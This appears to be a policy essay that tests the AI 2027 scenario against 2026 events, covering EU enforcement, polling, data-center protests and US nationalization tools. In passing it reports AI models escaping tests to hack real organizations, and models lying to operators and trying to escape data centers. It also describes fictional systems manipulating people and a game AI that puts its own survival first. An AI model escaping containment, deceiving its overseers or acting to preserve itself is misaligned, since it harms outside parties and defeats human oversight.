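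The footnote is therefore right that cooperation by company leaders makes the merger much easier, but it overstates how certain their cooperation makes the outcome. Somebody would probably sue, and the suit's effect would depend on whether a judge was willing to freeze the transfer in its first few weeks.

### What Europe can demand

Foreign regulators have an advantage over the Commerce Department, the regulator in the bills before Congress, because they don't answer to the President. The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, its executive, the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that the Commission can demand to evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine a company just for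 refusing to provide information. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission first used these powers within weeks, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, published on August 26. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about models that had broken out of tests that summer. OpenAI's had hacked Hugging Face, and Claude had attacked three organizations. The Commission may open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it was still assessing their answers on December 6.

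The AI Act may not cover what happened, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts questioned this in October. The exemption doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions, but that may not help the Commission. The Act defines such tests as trials of a system for its intended purpose, and although the models reached real computers, nobody intended them to escape.

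The EU's AI Act may not cover OpenBrain's strongest systems, because in AI 2027 the company uses them only for research. According to the Act's explanatory notes, the rules shouldn't apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights in the EU. Agent-2 fits that description well. Agent-3 fits it less well after July 2027, because OpenBrain trains a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, on its output. If OpenBrain sold Agent-3-mini in Europe, the Commission could argue that Agent-3 was essential to a product, though by then Agent-4 would be two months away.

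Europe has leverage over the products OpenBrain sells there. The Commission could threaten to restrict Agent-1 unless the company answered questions about its successors. But a fine of 3% of OpenBrain's 2026 revenue would be about $1.05 billion, or 11 days of sales. A ban would cost more, at $7 billion a year if Europe provided a fifth of that revenue, compared with the $40 billion OpenBrain spends on computing. A company that expects to build superintelligence within months might accept that loss, and leaving Europe would free up chips for research.

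The Netherlands has a different kind of leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Dutch government stopped exports or repairs of these machines, it would limit how many chips the US could get later, but OpenBrain would keep the ones it had. The US would probably retaliate, and its allies would have to risk that before they had proof of danger from the leaked memo.

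European officials may at least learn of trouble before the public does. On July 31, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed it of their incidents before the news came out, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The Commission also discussed the risks of Mythos with Anthropic before the model's launch. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU Commission Opens Formal AI Act Inquiry Into Anthropic's Unreleased Mythos Model* calls this an inquiry in its headline but describes only talks. OpenBrain might be less open, but its employees could use the Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act, which the law firm Sorainen says launched in November 2025. After the clearance rule takes effect, using the tool could be more dangerous than calling a reporter, because prosecutors could accuse the employee of passing American secrets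 to foreign officials.

The Commission's pace is also a problem. About five months separate OpenAI's disclosure in July from the earliest date for a formal investigation. If the Commission took that long to act after the memo leak, it would open its investigation of OpenBrain in March 2028, three months after superintelligence arrives in the race ending.

### How the allies stay in the dark

In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Britain's AI institute from seeing Agent-2 and Agent-3 by counting only release to outsiders as "deployment". The EU's law has a similar gap, because most of its duties depend on a model reaching the market. This part of the scenario has held up well, even though it was published before the European Commission could enforce the law. Britain could close the gap by asking for access before a company uses a model internally, but its institute can't require this because it relies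 on a voluntary agreement.

In *AI 2027*, US allies learn something about OpenBrain's progress two months before the memo leaks to the *New York Times*. In August 2027, the White House gives the other Five Eyes countries (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the US) useful information and limited access to some copies of Agent-3, because it wants their goodwill in case of a conflict with China. British experts could then see how far OpenBrain had advanced beyond its public products. But Agent-4 replaces Agent-3 as the company's best system in September, and in October the allies are furious to learn that they had seen only obsolete models. Officials who depend on Washington for access also have a reason not to complain in public.

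The US has cut off a close ally before. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Most members of Congress who voted for the act didn't know Roosevelt had promised Churchill that the cooperation would continue. In June 2026, the US took only days to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, a model already on sale. The US could withhold an unreleased model just as easily, and British testers had no legal right to demand access.

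## Would the public stay passive?

In *AI 2027*, most Americans disapprove of OpenBrain by July 2027, but the company carries on as before. This is plausible because voters can dislike AI and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. Political scientists distinguish a person's opinion on an issue from its salience, which is how high the issue ranks among that person's concerns. Politicians lose few votes by ignoring a common opinion on a low-salience issue, while donors and lobbyists on the other side may care a great deal about it. Politicians start to worry when voters care enough about the issue to vote for somebody else.

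Gun control is a good example. Large majorities of Americans had long supported background checks on all gun buyers, but Congress hadn't passed a major gun law in almost 30 years. On May 24, 2022, a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Soon afterward, 55% of voters rated gun policy extremely important to their vote, level with the economy, according to Gallup (2022). Congress passed a modest gun law a month after the shooting. By October, that share of voters had fallen to 38%.

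Voters in AI 2027 have about the same amount of time between the memo leak and the Oversight Committee's vote. So public concern can move Congress fast enough, at least when the President wants to sign the bill, as Biden did in 2022. In the race ending, opposition to OpenBrain fades in the months after the vote. The fall in concern by October suggests that some of that fading would probably happen even if Agent-5 manipulated nobody.

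### From 4% to 20%

AI 2027 measures the salience of AI with Gallup's decades-old question about the most important problem facing the country. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that only 4% of Americans will name AI in 2027, even though AI systems can hack on their own by then. The figure rises to 20% after the memo leak.

The host of AI Explained, a YouTube channel that reviewed the scenario, thought 4% underestimated how unhappy people would be about autonomous hackers. Kokotajlo and colleagues stood by the number in a reply to critics of *AI 2027*. They expected AI's most frightening abilities to stay secret, and they thought percentages in Gallup's poll tended to stay low even for problems that worry many people, such as climate change, which had stood at 1% the month before. They doubted that AI capable of hacking would cause more than four times as much concern as climate change.

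Harms expects even less alarm. In his version of summer 2027, the best models cost thousands of dollars a month to run at full strength, so most people see only demonstrations, which companies can fake. Much of the public has found clever excuses for believing that AI will never be good or won't change anything. AI systems lie to their operators and try to escape from data centers, but only alignment researchers care. He imagines that when the memo leaks, serious people will call the *New York Times* hyperbolic while President Trump does something else that fills the news. He takes the 20% figure to mean that "the vast majority of people still aren't taking it seriously".

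That last step infers too much from Gallup's question, since people can take a problem seriously without naming it first. In September 2026, only four answers reached 10%: government and poor leadership (30%), inflation (13%), the economy in general (11%) and immigration (10%). If 20% had named AI, it would have ranked second.

### Twelve people in 1,200

Gallup doesn't list AI separately. Its nearest category is "advancement of computers/technology", which Gallup's *Most Important Problem* puts at 1% in August and September 2026, up from less than 0.5% in each of the previous three months. That rise may mean little. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), the full results of the July survey, gives a sample of 1,200 adults. In a sample that size, 1% is about 12 people, and one extra answer can move the rounded figure from less than 0.5% to 1%.

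These months tested the AI Explained objection, because the Hugging Face hack had made autonomous hacking public knowledge, and the poll hardly moved. The 4% forecast therefore doesn't look too low, but secrecy isn't the reason. The poll result also casts doubt on the 20% forecast, because people who reacted little to a real break-in might also react little to a memo about one that hasn't happened yet.

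Part of the explanation may be that Americans already expected something like it. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported that nearly nine in ten thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the US within 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely. People who fear foreign AI may also conclude that America needs better AI, which is the White House's position in the scenario. The Hugging Face hack also did little harm to anyone outside the two companies.

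Gallup's technology category misses some concern about AI. The question is open-ended, people can give more than one answer, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may be counted under "unemployment/jobs", someone angry at technology billionaires under "gap between rich and poor" or "corporate corruption", and someone who wants Congress to regulate AI under "the government/poor leadership". Even if every answer in the technology, jobs, inequality and corporate corruption categories were about AI, the September total would be only about 4%. The government category is too large and varied to add in the same way. The technology category may also include people worried about phones or social media.

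A bigger limitation is that Gallup asks about the most important problem "today", while most of what people fear from AI lies in the future. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported in September 2026 that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In the same month, only 1% of adults named unemployment as the top problem. People will tend not to name a danger in response to this question until it causes harm, which could be too late with a misaligned superintelligence.

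### Growing dislike

People give much stronger answers when asked directly about AI. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, while 9% think it does more good than harm. The other 52% think it does equal amounts of both. Only 27% have at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly.

The change was sharpest among adults under 30. The share who see more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year, and the share with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41%. In the scenario, young people are the most likely to consider an AI a close friend. Such friendships are compatible with growing distrust, since this age group has become more negative about AI while using it a good deal.

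Other surveys also found pessimism about AI. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) reports similar pessimism about the next 20 years. In an international survey described by GZERO Media (2026), people in the US and Canada had the most negative views of AI's effect on society.

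Harms thought AI companies would be more popular than they are in the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that OpenAI's net approval was already −24 in spring 2025 and would get worse as people lost jobs. The scenario's net approval of −35 for OpenBrain in July 2027 now looks easy to believe. Harms's doubts about whether people grasp what AI can do have more support. Americans still told Gallup that AI performs worse than people at driving, medical advice and financial advice, though by smaller margins than in 2023. But 79% expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years.

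The White House in AI 2027 responds to this discontent with job training and unemployment insurance, and polling suggests this is a good choice. In a Milken Institute and Harris poll reported by Fortune (2026), 80% of Americans wanted the government to start preparing programs now to help workers through the transition, and 68% felt they were facing it alone. Help with jobs could satisfy many people who dislike AI without slowing OpenBrain.

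### Is 20% low?

Answers to Gallup's question can change very fast after a major shock, though they have changed less after smaller ones. In early September 2001 less than 1% of Americans named terrorism, and in October 46% did. The share naming the coronavirus rose from 13% in March 2020 to 45% in April.

| Event | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Terrorism | Less than 1% in early September | 46% in October |
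| Paris and San Bernardino attacks, 2015 | Terrorism | 3% in November | 16% in December |
| COVID pandemic, 2020 | Coronavirus | 13% in March | 45% in April |
| War with Iran, 2026 | War in the Middle East | Less than 0.5% in February | 8% in April |
| Memo leak, 2027 (fictional) | AI | About 4% | 20% in October |

20% is low compared with 2001 and 2020, but those shocks killed thousands of Americans or shut down most of daily life, while the memo leak kills nobody. A leak that moved the poll more than the 2015 attacks or a war with Iran would be remarkable. The forecast seems too high for a memo alone, and more reasonable for one that leaks when people are already losing jobs to AI and most of the public dislikes the company. If Agent-4 had also caused a disaster with many victims, 20% would be far too low.

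Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also expected a large rise when asked what share would name AI or technology in January 2028, with no leak specified. One snapshot of *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* shows an estimate of 11.7%, and another shows 19.3%. Either would be at least an elevenfold increase on September 2026. Some forecasters argued for a lower figure because even inflation and immigration were then in single or low double digits.

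New worries also push out old ones. Mentions of economic problems fell from 39% to 20% between September and October 2001, and from 39% to 21% between November and December 2015, though the economy hadn't suddenly recovered. If the scenario's standoff over Taiwan turned into fighting, the memo would have to compete with a war for attention, much as Harms expects it to compete with Trump.

An issue can matter to many voters even when few name it as the country's most important problem. In September 2022, three months after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, only 4% of Americans named abortion. Yet 42% of voters called it extremely important to their vote that fall, according to Gallup figures in The Dallas Express. Pew Research Center (2022) found that the share calling it very important rose from 43% in March to 56% in August, mainly because of a rise among Democrats. That August,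 voters in conservative Kansas rejected an amendment to remove abortion rights from the state constitution by 59% to 41%. The scenario's identical 4% for AI would be compatible with a large minority who cared enough to vote on AI if given the chance.

Kansas voters could act on abortion through a referendum, and the two parties took opposite sides on the issue. Voters angry about AI have no obvious way to act, because there is no such referendum and both parties have members who want strict rules and members who don't. Trust in businesses' use of AI has fallen even among Republicans, from 41% to 35% in a year.

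### Ten thousand people in Washington

The scenario's only protest before the leak draws 10,000 people to Washington in late 2026. That is a small crowd for the capital. At least 65,000 people marched there against nuclear power in May 1979, and millions joined the nationwide demonstrations against President Trump in 2025. But it is very large for a protest against AI. One of the largest up to early 2026, a march past AI companies' offices in London that February, drew a few hundred people, so in this respect the real public has been more passive than the fictional one.

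Strikes have been much larger. In 2023 about 11,500 film and television writers stopped work for 148 days, and some 160,000 actors joined them for most of that time. Pay was the main dispute, but both unions also wanted limits on AI. The writers' contract now stops studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts in place of a writer, and the actors won rules on digital copies of themselves.

They won because the studios couldn't make films without them. By June 2027, OpenBrain can do without most of its staff, and its customers are replacing theirs. Programmers whom nobody wants to hire can't threaten to strike. Workers have to use this kind of pressure against AI before it can replace them, when fewer of them feel the need.

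### Where the public has won

Local campaigns against data centers have achieved more than any march. Residents object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. A data center usually needs permission from a council whose members live nearby and must face those residents at the next election. National attention matters little in these decisions, because a few hundred angry people can fill a council meeting.

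The research group Data Center Watch counted 20 American data center projects, together worth $98 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. That was more than in all its earlier counts combined. In August, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a huge project linked to Amazon. Google withdrew a plan in Indianapolis in September, and Microsoft dropped one in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October.

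Much of this opposition delays data centers or moves them elsewhere, and where an AI company trains its models hardly matters for the scenario. Tucson's developer went ahead with its plans for the same site without having it annexed by the city, and Microsoft kept building in a neighboring village in Wisconsin.

Timing also limits the effect. OpenBrain does its decisive research in 2027 on chips it already has, and a large data center takes a year or more to build, so a campaign that stopped one in January 2027 would remove computing power that OpenBrain expected in 2028. Blocked projects will matter more if AI progresses more slowly than in the scenario or needs more computing power. *AI 2027* describes OpenBrain's progress as limited mainly by computing power from June 2027 onward, so it is surprising that the scenario leaves out local opposition.

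Some politicians want to turn the local fights into national policy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national moratorium on new data centers until there are strong regulations, McGuire notes in *The Coming AI Backlash*. McGuire, who works on technology policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks American politics can sustain neither a drastic pause nor the present near-absence of federal rules.

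### AI in the midterms

AI was a minor issue in the November 2026 elections. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters. Only 6% chose AI or data centers, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Republican and Democratic staff gave almost identical answers. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reported at the end of October that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. The Democrats' victory will give critics of AI companies control of committees in January, but that wasn't the main reason voters elected them.

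Gizmodo described polling in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had gained more in importance over the past year than any other, passing climate change, guns and abortion. Nearly four in five respondents were concerned that the government had no plan for AI.

Voters may also punish politicians over AI without mentioning it. In November 2025 Democrats beat two Republican members of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices, with more than 60% of the vote. Power bills dominated the campaign, and the candidates blamed data centers for part of the increase in bills. Pollsters would record most of those voters as worried about the cost of living. Anger over bills can stop a power contract, but it gives officials no reason to ask what OpenBrain's newest model does in tests.

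McGuire predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He relies on estimates that the abilities of leading models double about every four months, which would make the best ones about 250 times more capable by then. He expects job losses, cyberattacks and surveillance to turn general dislike of AI into personal grievances. His prediction is close to the slowdown ending, where AI is voters' top concern by March 2028. In both forecasts, public pressure peaks later than the date when superintelligence arrives in the race ending.

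McGuire also warns that the longer politicians wait, the more likely they are to react hastily to a crisis. The Oversight Committee would be a fair example of such a reaction.

### How long nuclear power took to decline

Opponents of nuclear power eventually helped stop the growth of an industry that had the support of governments and large companies. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, but they later canceled every order made after that year and placed no new ones for three decades after 1978. Protesters were only part of the cause, because electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates rose and construction costs soared. But lawsuits and hearings added to the delays, which made plants more expensive.

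The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 made the opposition much larger. Close to 200,000 people demonstrated in New York that September. The public stopped the next generation of plants, but utilities kept most existing reactors running and completed many unfinished ones. The output of these plants doubled, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from about 11% in 1980 to about 20% in the early 1990s.

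Opponents could sometimes stop a finished plant too. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to switch on their only nuclear power station. On Long Island, Suffolk County officials decided in 1983 that they couldn't evacuate people safely if the Shoreham plant had an accident, and refused to take part in emergency planning. The plant cost about $6 billion and never sold electricity commercially. In both cases opponents had a formal veto, or something close to one, over a plant they could see. In AI 2027, nobody outside OpenBrain and the White House has such a veto over Agent-4.

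Germany's nuclear phase-out shows that a country can respond both slowly and quickly to the same technology. Protesters occupied a planned reactor site at Wyhl in 1975, but the government did not agree to phase out nuclear power until around 2000. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. Within four days of the Fukushima disaster in Japan on March 11, 2011, Merkel ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down temporarily, and they never restarted. Parliament voted that summer to close the rest by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023.

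Merkel could act within days partly because the anti-nuclear movement had spent 35 years winning over voters, founding a party and preparing a plan. Her own party faced a state election two weeks after the Fukushima disaster, and lost it to a coalition led by the Greens. The movement against AI in 2027 would be only a few years old and have no party of its own, and the next national election would not come until the following year. A shock on the scale of Fukushima might still produce a shutdown, but there would be little organized opposition to take advantage of the memo leak.

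### Several shocks at once

A reader of AI 2027 who writes as Yitzi published an alternative, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*. In it, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest slow the growth of computing power and delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The scenario is optimistic only in that superintelligence comes later.

Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that this could happen. In their example, a crash, a war and public unrest each have a 30% chance. None is likely enough to appear in a scenario built from the most probable next steps, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The chance of all three, as in Yitzi's story, is then 0.3³, or about 3%.

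The public stays quiet in AI 2027 partly because the scenario leaves out events considered less likely. If unrest were given a 30% chance, the scenario would omit it, even though it would be expected in nearly a third of all futures. Readers who find the public too calm may therefore agree with AI 2027 about the odds of unrest. Harms similarly calls the whole story unrealistically smooth, while accepting that any particular interruption is unlikely.

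The effects of the three shocks would partly offset one another, though. A crash would cut the investment that pays for data centers, and a war could cut off the Taiwanese factories that make most of the chips, so either could slow AI whatever voters thought of it. But both would also give voters something else to worry about. Mentions of economic problems in Gallup's poll rose from 38% in January 2008 to 86% in February 2009, crowding out most other concerns. Public protest is most likely to slow AI in a year when the economy is growing, the country is at peace, and people have already begun to lose their jobs to AI.

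## Would the President take control of the companies?

In *AI 2027*, someone suggests in February 2027 that the government nationalize OpenBrain, meaning take ownership or full control of it. The President decides against this and moves toward soft nationalization, in which the state controls a company through contracts, security rules, board seats or orders but leaves it in private hands. Some critics expect the government to step in much sooner, and others expect the White House to be too erratic to follow any plan.

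### The project Aschenbrenner expected

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a government takeover in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. He predicted that officials would be asking in 2026 or 2027 whether the US needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that there would be some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He thought superintelligence would decide wars, so no government would leave it to a startup. He also argued that a startup couldn't protect it from Chinese spies and would have no lawful chain of command to govern its use. He expected officials to ignore the problem for a long time and then move all at once, as they had with COVID in early 2020.

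Aschenbrenner didn't think the government had to own the companies. He compared the arrangement he expected to the Pentagon's relationship with Lockheed Martin, and thought AI companies might join more or less voluntarily. The merger in AI 2027's slowdown ending is similar, and its date, November 2027, falls within the range he predicted. He and Kokotajlo's team disagree more about the order of events. Aschenbrenner expected the government's project to build superintelligence, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. In AI 2027, officials join the management of a company that already has Agent-4.

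In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. A year later, President Trump invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission, which opens the Department of Energy's laboratories and data to AI research. The Genesis Mission works with private companies and doesn't take over any of them.

In his comments for MIRI, Max Harms expects a less attentive President than the one in the scenario. He predicts that the President will "still not really get it" in May 2027, even after briefings, and that governments will remain mostly oblivious that summer. In the version of events he finds most plausible, the White House responds around October to reports that China has taken the lead by starting a "de-facto nationalization project" and pushing the companies to work together. He stresses that this isn't his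 median forecast. He also finds the Oversight Committee and control by contract plausible.

Harms's President acts because the US seems to be losing. The President in AI 2027 has less reason to act because OpenBrain stays ahead, and its leaders can always argue that interference would waste the lead. The real US was also ahead in mid-2026. Transformer reported that the research group Neo Research put the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro three to six months behind the best Western systems.

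### Why wait?

AI 2027 explicitly attributes the President's delay to his advisers from the technology industry, who warn that nationalization would ruin a profitable business. The story also implies a second reason, the government's dependence on the company's expertise. OpenBrain assures the President in August that its systems are fully obedient, and he has no good way to check. When officials consider replacing the chief executive, employee protests stop them. Harms also expects employees' loyalty to their companies to be a major obstacle. A government that seized OpenBrain's computers but lost its researchers might gain little.

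This dependence changes during 2027 as AI takes over the company's research. By October, Agent-4 has much of the expertise that officials would need, and it is the system they have most reason to distrust. If officials wait, the employees become less of an obstacle, but the project doesn't become any easier to run.

The scenario leaves out the price of a takeover, which may be the best reason to wait. *AI 2027* values OpenBrain at $1 trillion by early 2026. The Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes, so buying the whole company would cost about as much as the US military spends in a year. Congress would have to approve that money, whereas amending a contract costs little and needs no vote.

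American presidents have mostly taken over companies during wars or bankruptcies. Woodrow Wilson took control of the railroads in December 1917, eight months after the US entered the First World War, under a law that Congress had passed the year before. The government returned them in 1920. In 2009, the government took about 60% of General Motors because the company was bankrupt. In February 2027 OpenBrain is rich and the country is at peace, so the President's refusal fits this history. The refusal fits less well by August, when officials compare the mood to the worst part of the Cold War.

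### From a contract to a seizure

The table lists the government's main tools, roughly from the gentlest to the most forceful.

| Tool | What it gives the government | When AI 2027 uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Use of a company's models, on terms the company accepts | From late 2026; amended in October 2027 to create the Oversight Committee |
| Security rules | A say in who works on the models and how the company guards them | February and May 2027, through the contract |
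| Access deal | An early look at new models | February 2027, when OpenBrain briefs officials |
| Equity stake | Part of the company's value, and votes if the shares carry them | Never |
| Export controls | Power to keep chips or models from foreigners | August 2027, for chips |
| Defense Production Act order | First claim on what a company produces | Planned in August 2027; used in November in the slowdown ending |
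| Seizure | Full control | Discussed in February 2027 but never used |

The order is only approximate. The strongest control officials have over OpenBrain in October is the Oversight Committee, which the company accepts by contract. How much control an equity stake gives also depends on its terms. In August 2025 the government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion and took no board seat. Two months earlier, it had received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the President veto decisions such as closing certain plants. A golden share in OpenBrain with a veto over internal deployment would give the President more control than 10% of its ordinary stock.

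The Defense Production Act gives the President less power than its reputation suggests. He can require companies to accept defense contracts and fill them before other orders, and he can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. He can also subsidize production and demand information from industry. The Act gives competitors a defense against antitrust suits when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement. Someone who willfully disobeys an order faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000, and a court can order compliance. The original Act also allowed the President to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

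AI 2027 uses the Defense Production Act earlier than most readers will notice. A footnote gives OpenBrain's late-2026 contract a "DX" rating, the higher of the Act's two priority ratings. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any with a lower rating or none.

The merger of November 2027 goes much further. The President's power to allocate services and facilities might let him decide whose work runs in a data center first. That power doesn't clearly let him make an owner sell its chips or stop its research, and a President who went beyond the Act would risk losing in court, as Truman did over the steel mills. The antitrust protection suits the merger better because the rivals' leaders have agreed to cooperate, which is another reason the scenario needs their consent.

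The Act would also be an awkward way to obtain an unreleased model. Under the current regulations, a company can reject a priority order for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. Agent-2 fits that description well. Officials could change the regulations, but the company could challenge the new ones.

The power to demand information may be more useful. President Biden used it in an October 2023 order that required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a president could restore it without Congress. OpenBrain would then have to report on Agent-2 during training, instead of choosing when to brief the White House.

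In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. He never did, but Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Fortune's view that this would have been "a sort of soft nationalization" of the company's production. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he sensed the threat of nationalization behind many of the questions people asked him online.

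### What the White House did in 2026

The Trump administration's initial policy was to leave AI companies alone. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the later change in policy to Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities.

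In spring 2026 Anthropic planned to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. The White House objected on security grounds and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government too. Anthropic denied that it was short of computing power. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that officials had no legal authority to block the expansion, so Anthropic could have ignored them, though this would have damaged the relationship. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The White House delayed wider access but didn't prevent it. By early June Anthropic had added about 150 organizations, more than twice as many as it had planned to add in the spring.

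In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI promised to give the Commerce Department early access to their models. Trump then prepared to sign an executive order on testing, withdrew it at the last minute, and signed it about a week later. The order set up a voluntary system for evaluating advanced models, including early government access to those with strong hacking abilities. The policy analyst Dave Kasten thought its 30-day review period was reasonable, but asked what officials would learn about models that companies use only internally. Ball called the order a mistake that prepared the way for licensing, and objected that the administration had classified the details.

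The argument over this order is a small test of AI 2027's claim that industry advisers can talk a President out of acting. David Sacks, a technology investor who had been Trump's AI czar, led the attempt to stop the order. According to Transformer, he lost to Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. A voluntary testing program is much milder than nationalization, so Sacks might still win an argument over nationalization. But in AI 2027, nobody in the White House with comparable influence argues against the industry advisers in February 2027.

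Officials were also discussing equity stakes in the major AI companies, and Altman reportedly suggested to Trump that OpenAI could voluntarily give the government shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a tax that would take 50% of the companies' stock for a public fund. At Anthropic's valuation of about $900 billion, a 10% stake would be worth about $90 billion, ten times the Intel investment. Such a stake could make the government less willing to slow a company down, because the public would lose money along with the other shareholders.

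The most forceful step came on June 12, when export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it. American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the US as an export. A similar order on an unreleased model could therefore keep a company's foreign employees from working on it, much as OpenBrain's clearance rule does in May 2027. Export controls could restrict a company's research without its consent more than any other tool officials used in 2026.

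Trump's position kept changing in the fall. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On September 29 he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. Bloomberg then quoted him telling foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Two weeks later, Reuters reported the task force's first deadlines, which gave Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, as they had agreed to do, and made minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027.

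This record supports Harms's expectation of chaotic politics. The government tried to bar Anthropic as a supply chain risk while officials worked to give more agencies access to Mythos. AI 2027's President also changes course, but in response to events, and his advisers mostly agree. In 2026 it would have been hard to guess from one month to the next whether the White House would restrain, promote or punish a company.

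| Date in 2026 | Step | Does it bind a company? |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | White House asks Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos | No |
| May | Three companies promise early access | No |
| Early June | Executive order on testing and early access | No; it directs federal agencies, and companies take part voluntarily |
| June 12 | Export controls on Claude Fable 5 | Yes; the model stays off the market for 19 days |
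| June | Talk of equity stakes | No |
| September 29 | Accord with AI companies | No, though breaking a public promise could have legal consequences |
| October 4 | Super Intelligence Force | No |
| December 3 | Deadlines for safety teams and auditors | No; they put the accord's voluntary commitments into practice |

The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive the public, which might include a company that advertised a safety commitment and then ignored it. But the commission can choose not to sue, and an administration that relies on the companies' goodwill might prefer to warn them privately. Informal pressure can still work. OpenAI said it would comply with the June order, and few companies want to anger a White House that can take a product off the market in three days.

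### Sooner for products, later for research

The real White House intervened sooner than the one in AI 2027. In the scenario, officials have only a Pentagon contract at the end of 2026. By July 2026, real officials had asked one company to limit access to a model, arranged to test others before release, and forced the suspension of another. The Pentagon had contracts with several AI companies by the summer of 2025, more than a year ahead of the scenario. AI has also progressed more slowly than in the scenario, so the government acted when models were less capable than those in the scenario at the same date.

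Most of these steps affect who can use a finished model. The Oversight Committee in AI 2027 goes further and decides whether OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4 for its own research. In early December 2026, no federal official had clear legal power to make that decision for a real company. The January standards for internal controls could come closest, if they cover unreleased systems and somebody enforces them.

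Review before release also wouldn't slow research. At the pace it reaches with Agent-4, OpenBrain would make about four years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress during even a 30-day review.

Still, outside auditors could change the story. AI 2027 has no regular outside check on OpenBrain's internal systems before the memo leak. Outside evaluators see Agent-3-mini in July, but only a week before its release. If the companies meet the December deadline, auditors will be at work in the month when OpenBrain withholds Agent-2. They could tell officials what the company's briefing left out, if the company shows them the model. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, so the auditors may not look very hard.

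### What can a game predict?

The politics of *AI 2027* come partly from its authors' tabletop exercises, of which there were about 25. In his review, Harms asked Kokotajlo to publish statistics on how the exercises ended. None seem to be public, so outsiders can't say how often players nationalized the leading company.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, describes playing one of the team's exercises with about a dozen people who had experience in areas such as AI and national security. One played the President, another played the chief of staff, and a single player represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

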